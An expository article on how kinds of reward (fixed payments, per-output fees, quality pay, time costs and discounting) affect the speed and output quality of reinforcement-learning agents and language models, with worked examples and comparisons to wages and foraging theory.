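# How reward structure affects output quality and speed in trained AI agents

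## Rewards, outputs and the four kinds of payment

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The program, called the agent, acts within its surroundings, called the environment, and a reward function turns the outcome into a number. Training then alters the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers have long used the method for games and robots, and since OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 they have used it at scale on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

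Anyone who trains an agent to produce things such as summaries, proofs or packed boxes has to decide how to reward it. The reward can be a fixed amount, an amount for each finished item, an amount that rises with quality, or a mixture of these. The decision resembles an employer's choice between a salary, a piece rate and a bonus, and it affects how many items the agent produces, how good they are and how long each one takes.

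### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and training changes that rule. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which may be zero. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

The sum often gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives n steps from now is multiplied by γⁿ. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that this keeps the return finite when a task has no end, and that it also favours speed. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. A discount factor therefore mildly penalises delay, even where nobody thinks of it as a penalty.

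Some tasks, such as sorting parcels around the clock, never end. The natural measure of an agent's success in these tasks is the reward rate, the average reward per unit of time over a long run. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) objects to discounting in such cases, partly because the solution then depends on where the agent starts. The practical difference between discounting and maximizing average reward can be small, though. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) evaluates agents by their average reward but trains them with discounted algorithms, reasoning that a discount factor close enough to 1 yields a policy that also maximizes average reward.

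Language models fit the same scheme, with a few oddities described in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Each action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one). The state, the information the policy acts on, is the prompt plus the text so far. An episode is one complete response, and the reward usually comes once, at the end. Nearly all training software sets γ to 1, so a correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 5,000. A lower value would favour short answers. At γ = 0.999, a final reward of 1 would shrink to about 0.82 for a 200-token response and to 0.37 for a 1,000-token one. Yang and colleagues regard this option as largely unexplored. They also note that the model ends its own episodes by producing an end marker, so the policy learns how long to work, whereas in most games the environment ends the episode.

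Rewards can also be given partway through a response. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish rewards for a whole response, for each reasoning step and for each token. With a reward for the whole response, the return is that one score. With a reward for each step (a process reward), the return is the sum of the step scores, so it can depend on the number of steps as well as their quality.

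### Quantity, quality and throughput

Quantity is the number of finished outputs, and quality is a score for each output, here from 0 to 1. Time per output can be measured in seconds, steps or tokens. Throughput is the number of successful outputs per unit of time, so measuring it requires a standard of success.

The link between time and quality is the quality curve, q(t), which gives the quality of an output after time t. A convenient form is

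q(t) = 1 − exp(−kt)

where k sets how fast quality builds up. The curve starts at zero, rises steeply and then flattens as it nears 1. Take an agent that writes summaries of articles from a queue, with k = 0.5 per minute. One minute of work gives a quality of 0.39, two minutes give 0.63, four give 0.86 and ten give 0.99. The first minute adds 0.39 and the tenth adds less than 0.005.

This assumed shape captures diminishing returns and keeps the algebra simple, but real tasks may not follow it. A proof, for example, may be worth nothing until it is complete. Quality can also fall with time. Yang and colleagues note that longer generation helps on complex problems, but excessive length brings verbosity and accumulated errors.

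Suppose the client accepts only summaries of quality 0.8 or better. An agent that spends one minute on each finishes 60 an hour, but none are acceptable, so its throughput is zero. At four minutes each it delivers 15 acceptable summaries an hour, and at ten minutes only 6. The fastest pace that meets the standard is about 3.2 minutes per summary, or between 18 and 19 an hour.

### The four payments and the time cost

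Developers can reward this agent with four kinds of payment. A fixed payment is given once per episode or once per time step, regardless of what the agent produces. A flat fee per output is the same for every finished summary, good or bad. Quality pay rises with the measured quality of the summary. A time cost, which developers can combine with any of them, is a deduction for each second, step or token used.

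The table applies all five to the summary writer, using invented rates of 1 per episode, 0.2 per minute, 0.5 per summary, 1 times the quality score, and a time cost of 0.1 per minute. An episode is a single summary in the left half of the table and, in the right half, an hour of work on a queue that never runs empty.

| | One summary: 1 min | 4 min | 10 min | One hour: 1 min each | 4 min each | 10 min each |
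|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries finished | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 15 | 6 |
| Quality of each | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Fixed, per episode | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed, per time step | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Flat fee per output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Quality pay | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 23.6 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| Time cost | −0.1 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

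Quality pay rewards slow work on a single summary but fast work over an hour of summaries. With a single summary, the agent earns more by spending ten minutes than four, and would earn more still with twenty, because the extra minutes take no time from other work. Over an hour, sixty poor summaries earn 23.6 and six excellent ones earn 6.0. The rate of pay is the same in both cases, but when summaries are queued, every minute spent on one is lost to the next.

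The effect of the time penalty also depends on where the episode ends. If the episode is a single summary, subtracting the penalty from the quality reward leaves 0.29, 0.46 and −0.01 for the three paces, so four minutes becomes the best. If the episode is the whole hour, the penalty subtracts 6 from every policy's total and leaves their ranking unchanged. Predicting a payment's effect therefore requires knowing what counts as an episode and whether the agent controls its length, as well as the kind of payment.

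In practice, developers combine different kinds of reward. Yang and colleagues report that developers currently typically handle several objectives with a fixed weighted sum, for example by adding points for correctness and subtracting points for length. Reward shaping is the general term for adding rewards to those of the original task to guide or speed up learning.

### From payments to changes in the policy

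Most training of language models uses policy gradients. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) start from the expected return and derive how to change the network's weights to increase it. Because nobody can add up the returns of every possible output, they rewrite the gradient as an average, over outputs sampled from the current policy, of the return multiplied by the gradient of the output's log-probability. The model writes an output, the reward function scores it, and the update changes the probability of the choices that produced it in proportion to the score.

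Raw scores are a noisy training signal. If every summary scores between 7 and 8, each update pushes up whatever the model happened to write, and random variation hides the difference between good and bad summaries. Subtracting a baseline, roughly the score expected on that task, reduces this noise. The result is called the advantage, which is positive for a better output than usual and negative for a worse one. A baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, because probabilities must sum to one and an equal push on all the options cancels out. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) estimates the baseline with a second network, the critic. Shen and colleagues observe that the critic must have the same capacity as the model, which roughly doubles memory and computation.

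Group-normalised training does without the critic. The best-known version is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. It samples several responses to one prompt and computes for each

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If four summaries of the same article receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.22. The summaries' advantages are then −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and every token in a summary has that summary's advantage.

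Adding a fixed 10 to each reward raises the mean by 10 and leaves the advantages unchanged. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 also leaves them unchanged because, as Shen and colleagues note, the division removes the reward scale. The overall size of the rewards therefore doesn't affect the update, provided the components keep their proportions.

Even the proportions can fail to hold within a group. *APR* (2026), a paper on trimming redundant reasoning, considers the case where every response is correct. Subtracting the mean removes the constant reward for correctness, leaving only the length term. If four equally good summaries take 1, 2, 3 and 4 minutes, and the reward falls by 0.1 per minute, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, as large as those that quality alone produced above. Reducing the deduction to 0.01 per minute leaves the advantages practically unchanged, so a deduction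 intended to have only a slight effect acts at full strength wherever quality does not vary.

The division also shifts weight between easy and hard prompts. When each attempt either succeeds or fails and a share p succeeds, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives a weight of 1/√(p(1−p)) on each small improvement in the success rate. This weight is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 3 for one it solves seven times in eight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that lopsided prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only of the rarer outcome. With seven successes and one failure, the failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each success gets 0.38, an average size of 0.66, compared with 1 for an even split. Lopsided prompts do get more weight than they would if only the mean were subtracted from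 the rewards. Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division, removes this extra weight and restores the difference between a time penalty of 0.1 and one of 0.01.

*What Broke & Why* describes a second quirk that affects speed. GRPO averages its loss over the tokens of each response, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token wrong answer. Training therefore slightly favors long wrong answers over short ones, though nobody wrote that preference into the reward.

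### Training reward, promised pay and price

So far, "payment" has been a metaphor for a number used in training to update the agent's weights. The agent can't save or spend this number, but the changes in its behaviour persist after training, when rewards are no longer computed.

A promise in a prompt, such as a $200 tip for a perfect summary, is text, and in Yang and colleagues' scheme it belongs to the state, along with the rest of the prompt. The promise does not change the model's weights, and the tip need not be paid. But it may alter the response, as any sentence in a prompt may, and researchers have tested how much it does.

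Training can teach a model to respond to a number in its prompt. Yang and colleagues describe a method called LCPO, which puts a length budget in the prompt and combines the reward for correctness with a penalty based on length, so that the model learns to keep to the budget. A model could learn to respond to a sum of money in the same way if the rewards in training varied with that sum.

The price is what a customer pays the provider, for example per token or per month. It plays no part in the training update. A provider that charges per token earns more from long answers, but the model learns to write them only if its training favours them. The price could affect the policy only through the design of the reward, which commercial motives can influence.

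### How far the comparison with wages goes

Employers chose between these kinds of payment long before anyone trained an agent. A salary corresponds to the fixed payment per episode, an hourly wage to the fixed payment per time step, and a piece rate, which pays a set sum for each unit however long it took, to the flat fee per output. Economists have worked out what effects mixtures of these payments should have and have run experiments with piece rates. Their central worry is that a payment encourages whatever it measures, so someone paid by the piece may let quality slide, and this applies well to trained agents too.

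Economic models of pay usually assume that work is unpleasant or tiring, so a worker stops when another hour is no longer worth the money. This assumption does not carry over to trained agents, because an agent's return contains only rewards. If time is not penalized, a policy that spends ten minutes on a summary for a gain of 0.001 is better than one that forgoes the gain. The closest equivalent to a dislike of effort is a penalty, common in training language models, for drifting from a reference copy of the model. However, it discourages changes towards less work as well as more, so it does not act as a dislike of effort.

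Taking longer reduces an agent's total reward only where the reward function or the environment makes it do so. A time penalty does this explicitly, while a discount factor below 1 does it implicitly by reducing the value of later rewards. A length limit does it abruptly. In ThinkPrune, a method that Yang and colleagues describe, a response that exceeds its token limit earns zero. In a queue, an agent that spends longer on one output has less time for the others and loses the reward they would have earned.

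Two of the usual reasons for paying a salary also do not apply to trained agents. First, a fixed wage protects workers from income that swings with luck, which they tend to dislike. An agent trained on expected return gains nothing from this protection, because a certain reward of 0.5 is worth the same to it as an even chance of 0 or 1. Second, pay has to be high enough to attract workers, who can turn a job down. An agent cannot refuse the job, so raising its fixed payment can change its behaviour only if its actions affect whether, or for how long, it receives the payment.

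## Fixed payments: when a constant changes behaviour

Suppose the summary writer receives 5 points at the start of every episode, whatever it does next. Every policy's expected return rises by 5, so the best policy remains the best by the same margin. In group-normalised training, subtracting the group mean cancels the 5 points exactly. In training without a baseline, they only add noise.

With a discount factor below 1, the payment must also arrive at a fixed time to leave behaviour unchanged. A constant given at the end of an episode loses value with every step of delay, so it acts as a small reward for ending early.

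A bonus for finishing, or for putting the answer in the right format, is fixed in size but is not a constant, because the agent's actions determine whether it earns the bonus. Suppose four attempts at a hard problem are all wrong, but two follow the required format and earn 0.1 for it. The group mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and training favours the format as strongly as it would with a larger bonus. Once all four attempts follow the format, the bonus no longer affects the advantages. It still discourages lapses, because if one of four otherwise equal attempts breaks the format, that attempt gets an advantage of −1.73.

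### A payment at every step

If the agent receives c at every step, an episode of T steps adds

c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

to the return, or simply cT without discounting. If every episode has the same length, this sum is the same for all policies. If the work never ends, the sum is c/(1 − γ), again the same for all, and for that reason a time wage in continuing work has no effect of its own. But if the agent's actions affect T, the payment rewards or penalises length. For a language model a step is a token, and subtracting the group mean does not remove a constant per token, because the responses in a group differ in length.

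In one example task, success gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can succeed at step 5 at the earliest, can quit at any step, and has at most 100 steps. Without discounting, the returns are as follows.

| Payment per step | Quit at step 1 | Succeed at step 5 | Succeed at step 100 | Never finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +0.02 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.9 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
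| −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −29 | −30 |

With a reward of +0.02 per step, an agent that never finishes gets more total reward than one that finishes at once, and the best policy is to stall until the last step and then succeed. With −0.02 per step, finishing at once is best. With −0.3, the penalty for five steps is larger than the reward for success, so the agent quits.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing a task and a constant c at every step. Finishing at step 5 returns more than quitting at step 1 if 1 + 5c is greater than c, so a penalty for slowness has to keep c between −0.25 and 0. This assumes the agent always succeeds. If a five-step attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected return is p + 5c, and c has to be above −p/4. Early in training, when perhaps one attempt in 25 succeeds, that limit is −0.01. A penalty of 0.02 per step that would make a competent agent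 faster can therefore teach an untrained one to quit before it has learned the task.

Discounting offers some protection against stalling. Delaying success by one step earns another payment of c but shrinks the reward for success, so delay increases the return only if c exceeds 1/γ − 1, which is about 0.0101 at γ = 0.99. A payment of 0.02 still encourages stalling, because success is worth 1.06 at step 5 and 1.64 at step 100. With a payment of 0.005, finishing early is better, because success is worth 0.99 at step 5 and 0.69 at step 100.

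These effects arise because the payment stops when the episode ends. If the agent kept receiving 0.02 per step until step 100 whether or not it had finished, the step payments would amount to a fixed payment of 2.0 per episode under every policy. The total would be 3.0 if the agent succeeded, regardless of when, and 2.0 if it never finished.

### Survival bias and termination bias

Researchers in imitation learning met this problem without having set a constant. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, an agent learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given action in a given state came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D. Two common reward formulas were −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both rank expert-like actions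 above others, but at every step the first rewards the agent and the second penalises it.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, tested how much an agent could learn from the sign of its reward alone. They trained it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls into a bad pose, and replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5. The agent received the same positive reward, about 0.69, at every step and had no demonstrations. It scored around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and did better than behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrations by supervised learning. Staying upright prolonged the episode and so increased the total reward, which was enough to teach the agent a good part of the task.

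With the same formula, an agent given 600 human demonstrations failed to learn either of two tasks with a simulated robot arm, which had to reach a block or push one block next to another as quickly as possible. Kostrikov and colleagues explain the failure with an example in which an expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. An agent can instead step back from the second state to the first and repeat the opening move, collecting its reward twice. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this detour reduces the agent's total discounted reward only if the reward for the opening move is less than about 2% of the reward for the last move. With a fully trained discriminator, it would be about 63%.

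Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, ran a broader test on five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey, it must first fetch a key and open a door. Only success ends an episode early in these two. In the other three, some failures also end it early. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends the episode, but this counts as success only if the agent has already opened the red door. In DistShift, the agent must cross a room to the goal, and touching lava ends the episode. The agents learned from 1,000 expert runs of about ten steps each, except where the reward was a pure constant and the demonstrations were not used. The success rates below come from 20 test runs for each of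 three random seeds.

| Reward per step | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, +0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Learned, always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant, −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned, always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Learned, either sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

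Positive rewards produced what Jena and colleagues call survival bias. The agents almost never finished a task, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Training the discriminator on a thousand demonstrations barely helped, which suggests that the sign of the reward mattered far more here than the information it carried.

Negative rewards produced termination bias, a tendency to end the episode as quickly as possible. In Empty, the only way to end early was to succeed, so a constant reward of −0.69 solved the task without demonstrations. In RedBlueDoors, the quickest way to end the episode is to open the blue door immediately, and the same constant never succeeded. In GoToDoor, the agent went to the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. Jena and colleagues accordingly give the success rate as 0.25 in their text, although their table has 0.38. With learned negative rewards,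 GoToDoor episodes were shorter on average than with rewards that could be positive or negative, but fewer succeeded.

The formula log D − log(1 − D) gives positive rewards for actions like the expert's and negative rewards for actions unlike them. Jena and colleagues support this formula with an idealised calculation. If expert actions receive a reward of R and all others receive zero, an agent gains by hovering just short of the goal whenever the discount factor γ exceeds 0.618, which it nearly always does in practice. If the other actions receive −R instead, the agent never gains by hovering.

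The formula is less neutral early in training. Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed out that a discriminator easily recognises an untrained agent, so the agent receives mostly negative rewards at first and learns to end episodes quickly. They saw this in survival tasks, where the aim is to keep going. All five of Jena and colleagues' tasks have a goal to reach, so their results do not show whether the formula works in survival tasks.

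Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy was to continue the rewards after the episode ends. They added a state that the agent enters on finishing and never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it in place of the implicit zero. With this change the agent learned both robot-arm tasks. But the method assigns the same value to every kind of ending. In Jena and colleagues' version, the success rate was 1.00 on Empty and only 0.26 on GoToDoor, where three doors out of four are wrong. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) also notes that developers have to modify the environment to add the extra state, which makes a finite task endless.

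### Choosing the sign deliberately

Later designers chose the sign separately for each task. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) learned reward functions for a simulated aircraft from judgements about which of two flights was better. Such comparisons fix the flights' scores only up to a constant, so the researchers had to choose the constant themselves. For a landing task, where the end of an episode usually means success, they made all rewards negative so that the agent would not delay landing. For two tasks of fixed length, they made the rewards positive and called that choice arbitrary. The formula above supports this, because the constant adds the same total to every episode of a task.

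*IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar correction for an agent that recommends ventilator settings in intensive care, trained on the records of 12,572 patients. The agent earns up to 1 point per hour for keeping blood pH, oxygen and other measurements within safe ranges. Alone, this would reward keeping a stable patient on the ventilator, so Yousuf and colleagues also deduct 1 point per hour, equal to the maximum safe-range reward. The sum of these two terms is never above zero in any hour, so prolonging ventilation cannot raise their total.

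The third component of the reward partly undoes this. At every step the agent receives a payment proportional to the patient's ventilator-free days, usually counted out of 28 or 30. Yousuf and colleagues argue that this does not encourage long episodes, because the payment falls to zero as ventilation approaches the limit. The payment per step does fall, but the total rises at first. With a 28-day limit, the undiscounted total for a patient who comes off the ventilator alive after T days is proportional to T(1 − T/28), which rises until day 14. With their discount factor of 0.99 per hour, it peaks after about a week. If all measurements are in range, the other two components cancel, and the agent earns more for a week of ventilation than for a day.

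The evaluation does not show whether this matters in practice. The trained agent's value estimates were lower for longer episodes, with a correlation of −0.33, compared with −0.31 under a reward based on mortality alone. The evaluation used only past records, and the agent treated no patients.

### How a constant changes learning

Adding a constant to the reward can change how an agent learns the best policy, even when it doesn't change which policy is best. Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate Q(s, a), the return that follows from taking action a in state s, and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. In a neural network, these estimates usually start near zero. Adding a constant b to every reward of an endless task shifts all the true values by b/(1 − γ) but doesn't change the starting estimates.

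*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a constant b to every reward is equivalent to keeping the original reward and changing the agent's starting value estimates. With b = −0.5 and a discount factor γ = 0.99, the true values fall by 50. When the agent tries an action, its estimate for that action falls towards the true value. Estimates for untried actions stay near zero, so those actions look better and the agent tries them next. A negative constant therefore encourages exploration, while a positive one makes untried actions look poor and keeps the agent to what it knows. A positive constant is useful in offline learning, where the agent trains on a fixed set of records and cannot find out that an unfamiliar action is worse than its estimate.

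The experiments went in the predicted direction. In offline learning, adding a positive constant to the reward in two existing algorithms improved the results, and adding a negative one made them worse. In five simulated locomotion tasks, Sun and colleagues trained three value networks on the same experience with reward shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picked one network at random for each policy update. This method beat the standard algorithm in all five tasks and versions with several unshifted networks in most of them. In a car-control task and four grid worlds, a shift of −0.5 helped the agent explore.

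In one study, a well-known curiosity bonus made exploration worse when combined with Q-learning. The bonus rewards unfamiliar states, and every state is unfamiliar at the start of training, so it acts as a positive constant. Subtracting 1 or 1.5 from the bonus made it improve exploration instead.

Some of these gains may have another cause. The equivalence holds when the constant continues forever, but the grid worlds end at a goal. Unless the training code keeps applying −0.5 after the end, the shift also penalises each extra step, which directly rewards reaching the goal sooner. The same doubt applies to the offline tests on Hopper, where a positive constant rewards the robot for staying upright. Sun and colleagues do not separate the two effects, and they say they have no theory for choosing the size of the shift. Group-normalised training keeps no value estimates, so a constant per episode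 cannot affect its exploration in this way.

An industrial example shows how sensitive learning can be to such a shift. In *A study on a Q-Learning algorithm application to a manufacturing assembly problem*, Neves, Vieira and Neto (2021) trained an agent to order the eight tasks of assembling a toy aeroplane. Each completed task earned a constant minus the time it took, and an impossible task, such as fitting a part before its support, brought a large penalty. A complete assembly always has eight tasks, so the constant adds the same amount to every workable sequence, and the fastest one still scores highest. Yet in 120 training runs for each value of the constant, more runs ended without a workable sequence when the constant was smaller. The average assembly time was shortest at a constant of 8, and almost no runs failed at 9 or above.

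Neves and colleagues suggest that with negative constants the agent could not tell ordinary rewards from penalties. But in the runs that compared constants from 0 to 15, the penalty was a million points, while an ordinary task took away a few hundred at most. If the agent's value estimates started at zero, they are a likelier explanation. The fastest sequence takes 64 time units, so its total reward is 0 with a constant of 8 and positive with 9. Below 8, even the best sequence has a negative value, while an impossible task that the agent has never tried still has an estimate of zero, so the agent can choose that task when training stops.

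In these runs, the agent received the constant for every task except impossible ones. Episodes also stopped after eight attempts, so the agent missed the constant once for each impossible task it tried. With a constant of 9 and other settings tuned, 115 of 120 runs found one of the two fastest sequences after 6,500 practice assemblies. When Neves and colleagues barred impossible tasks instead of penalising them, 780 assemblies were enough for a success rate of 98.3%.

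## A flat fee per output mixed with pay for quality

A flat fee per output is also a constant, but the agent decides how often it collects the fee. Suppose the summary writer from before has a queue that never runs empty. For each summary, it spends a changeover time s loading the next article and a time t working, then receives a flat fee a plus b times the summary's quality. The quality score is accurate here; the next section covers payments that miss part of the quality.

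One cycle lasts t + s and brings in a + b·q(t), so the reward rate is

R(t) = (a + b·q(t)) / (t + s).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best t:

b·q′(t) = (a + b·q(t)) / (t + s) = R.

The left side is the payment added by one more moment of work on the current summary. The right side is the average payment per moment, counting time spent switching between summaries. The agent earns the most if it keeps working on a summary while the left side is larger and then moves on. A higher fee does not change the left side, because extra work on a summary does not raise its fee. But it increases the right side, so the best moment to stop comes earlier.

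With the quality curve q(t) = 1 − exp(−kt), the condition becomes

(1 + a/b)·exp(kt) = 1 + kt + ks.

The fee a and the pay per unit of quality b affect the best policy only through their ratio, a/b. At the start of a summary, work adds quality at the rate k, so it earns bk per unit of time. An agent that hands in blank summaries collects one fee per changeover, or a/s per unit of time, where s is the changeover time. Once a/b reaches ks, blank summaries pay at least as well as any amount of work, and the best policy spends no time working on summaries.

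The table sets k, s and b to 1, so that this limit is a fee of 1.

| Flat fee a | Time per output | Quality of each | Outputs per unit of time | Total quality per unit of time | Reward rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | a |

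A fee of 0.5 increases the number of outputs by about 41% and reduces the total quality per unit of time by about 16%. Half that fee increases outputs by 19% and reduces total quality by less than 4%. The smaller fee has little effect on total quality because an agent paid only for quality works at the pace that maximizes it, and small changes of pace near a maximum lose little. However, the quality of each summary falls as soon as any fee is added, so a client who reads them one at a time would notice the effect of even the smaller fee.

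A developer who watched only the reward might miss a drop in total quality. Suppose an agent has learned the best pace for quality pay alone, and the developer then adds a fee of 0.5 per output and resumes training. The agent earns 0.55 per unit of time at the old pace and 0.60 at the new best pace. Its reward rises by 8% during training, while total quality falls by 16%.

The changeover time determines how much the agent gains by spending longer on each summary. The first section's table had no changeover, so one-minute summaries earned more per minute than better ones even under pure quality pay. Half-minute summaries would have earned still more, because the reward rate always rises as t shrinks when s = 0. With k = 0.5 per minute and a one-minute changeover, quality pay alone leads to 1.7 minutes of work and a quality of 0.58. A five-minute changeover leads to 3.3 minutes and a quality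 of 0.81, just above the client's standard of 0.8. That table's fee of 0.5 equals bks for a one-minute changeover, so adding it to the quality pay would produce blank summaries.

A wage or a time cost that runs throughout only shifts the reward rate by a constant, so here too it leaves the best pace unchanged. If a wage w covers only the time spent writing and not the changeovers, the reward rate is

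(a + b·q(t) + wt) / (t + s) = w + (a − ws + b·q(t)) / (t + s),

so the wage acts like a reduction of ws in the fee. In the table's units, a wage of 0.5 for writing time alone would cancel a fee of 0.5 and return the agent to 1.15 units of work per summary.

### The marginal value theorem

The ecologist Eric Charnov derived the same condition in 1976 for animals that feed in patches. A bird in a berry bush finds food more and more slowly as it strips the bush, and it has to fly to reach the next one. According to Charnov's marginal value theorem, the bird should leave when its current rate of intake has dropped to the average for the whole habitat, including flying time. The food from one bush corresponds to the quality pay for one output, and the flight to the changeover. A flat fee would correspond to a fixed helping of food at each new bush, and the bird should then leave sooner.

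The rule also covers outputs that differ. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) models scientists who choose how long to develop projects of differing value and which ones to abandon. By the renewal-reward theorem, a policy's long-run payoff is the average benefit per project divided by the average time per project. The proof assigns a fixed value to each unit of time and calculates each project's surplus by subtracting the value of the time spent developing it from its benefit. At the correct value, the expected surplus from development equals the value of the time it takes to discover a project. This value per unit of time is also the best attainable long-run payoff.

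Because the agent values its time at the same rate on every job, a fee on some outputs makes it work faster on all of them. Suppose half the articles in the queue carry a fee of 1, the rest carry none, and the agent cannot skip any. The average fee is 0.5, and the best policy spends 0.52 units of time on every summary, including those with no fee. A developer who used a fee to speed up routine work would also get hastier work on jobs whose payment had not changed.

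### When the fee drops out

Now give the agent a single output and charge it c for each unit of time. It maximises

a + b·q(t) − ct,

and the best t satisfies b·q′(t) = c. The fee has disappeared. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses the same criterion for reasoning models, the language models that write out long chains of thought before answering: another unit of computation is worthwhile while the improvement expected from it exceeds its cost. With b = k = 1 and c = 0.1, the agent works for 2.30 units of time and reaches a quality of 0.90, whether the fee is 0 or 100. The fee can still matter if the agent may decline the task, since it can turn an unprofitable task into a profitable one.

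The queue follows the same equation with the reward rate in place of c. A developer sets c in advance, but the reward rate depends on the payments, and a fee raises it.

Discounting brings the fee back even for a single output. If a payment loses value continuously at a rate ρ, the agent maximises exp(−ρt)·(a + b·q(t)). Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive one rule for such decisions across ecology, economics and machine learning: wait while the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate. The growth rate here is proportional, b·q′(t)/(a + b·q(t)). A fee makes the total payment larger without making it grow any faster in absolute terms, so its proportional growth falls to the discount rate sooner. For the usual quality curve, the best time is

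t = (1/k)·ln[(1 + k/ρ) / (1 + a/b)],

or zero if that is negative.

The next table compares the three settings, again with k and b at 1. The changeover in the queue is 1, and the time cost and discount rate are both 0.1. Each cell gives the time spent and the resulting quality.

| Flat fee a | Endless queue | One output, time cost | One output, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15, quality 0.68 | 2.30, quality 0.90 | 2.40, quality 0.91 |
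| 0.5 | 0.52, quality 0.40 | 2.30, quality 0.90 | 1.99, quality 0.86 |
| 1 | 0, quality 0 | 2.30, quality 0.90 | 1.70, quality 0.82 |

A discount rate of 0.1 is high, equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.905 per unit of time. At a discount factor of 0.99, a fee of 1 still cuts the time the agent spends on an output by about 0.69, but the agent would spend 4.61 without the fee, so quality falls only from 0.99 to 0.98.

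A flat fee therefore makes an agent hurry only if finishing early brings a payment sooner. In the queue, it brings the next payment sooner. Under discounting, the current payment is worth more if it arrives early. Neither applies when a language model trains on one prompt per episode with a discount factor of 1. A fee for any finished answer then rewards the model for finishing but not for finishing quickly, like the format bonus in the previous section.

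### The price of time in animals and people

Psychologists had long measured how fast a rat presses a lever for food, but standard reinforcement learning models covered only the choice of action. *How fast to work* (Niv, Daw and Dayan, 2005) added the choice of speed. Its simulated rat picks an action and the delay τ with which to carry it out, to maximise average reward minus penalties per unit of time.

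Acting fast has a cost in this model, K/τ, which grows as the delay shrinks. Acting slowly also has a cost. As Niv (2007) explains in *Cost, Benefit, Tonic, Phasic*, a slow action postpones its own reward and every later one as well. The average net reward rate R measures that loss, so a delay of τ costs Rτ. If the chance that a press brings food does not depend on the delay, the best delay minimises K/τ + Rτ:

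τ = √(K/R).

At that point K/τ² = R, which has the same form as b·q′(t) = R. The rat waits until the effort it saves by waiting a moment longer is worth no more than the reward from an average moment. The summary writer has no dislike of effort, and in its equation the quality lost by rushing takes the place of the rat's effort.

With K = 1 and presses worth 1 each on average, the best delay is 2 and the net reward rate is 0.25. Doubling the value of each press to 2 halves the best delay to 1 and quadruples the net reward rate to 1. In *Tonic dopamine*, Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006) describe the best delay as inversely proportional to the average reward rate, but with this cost of speed it is inversely proportional to the square root of that rate.

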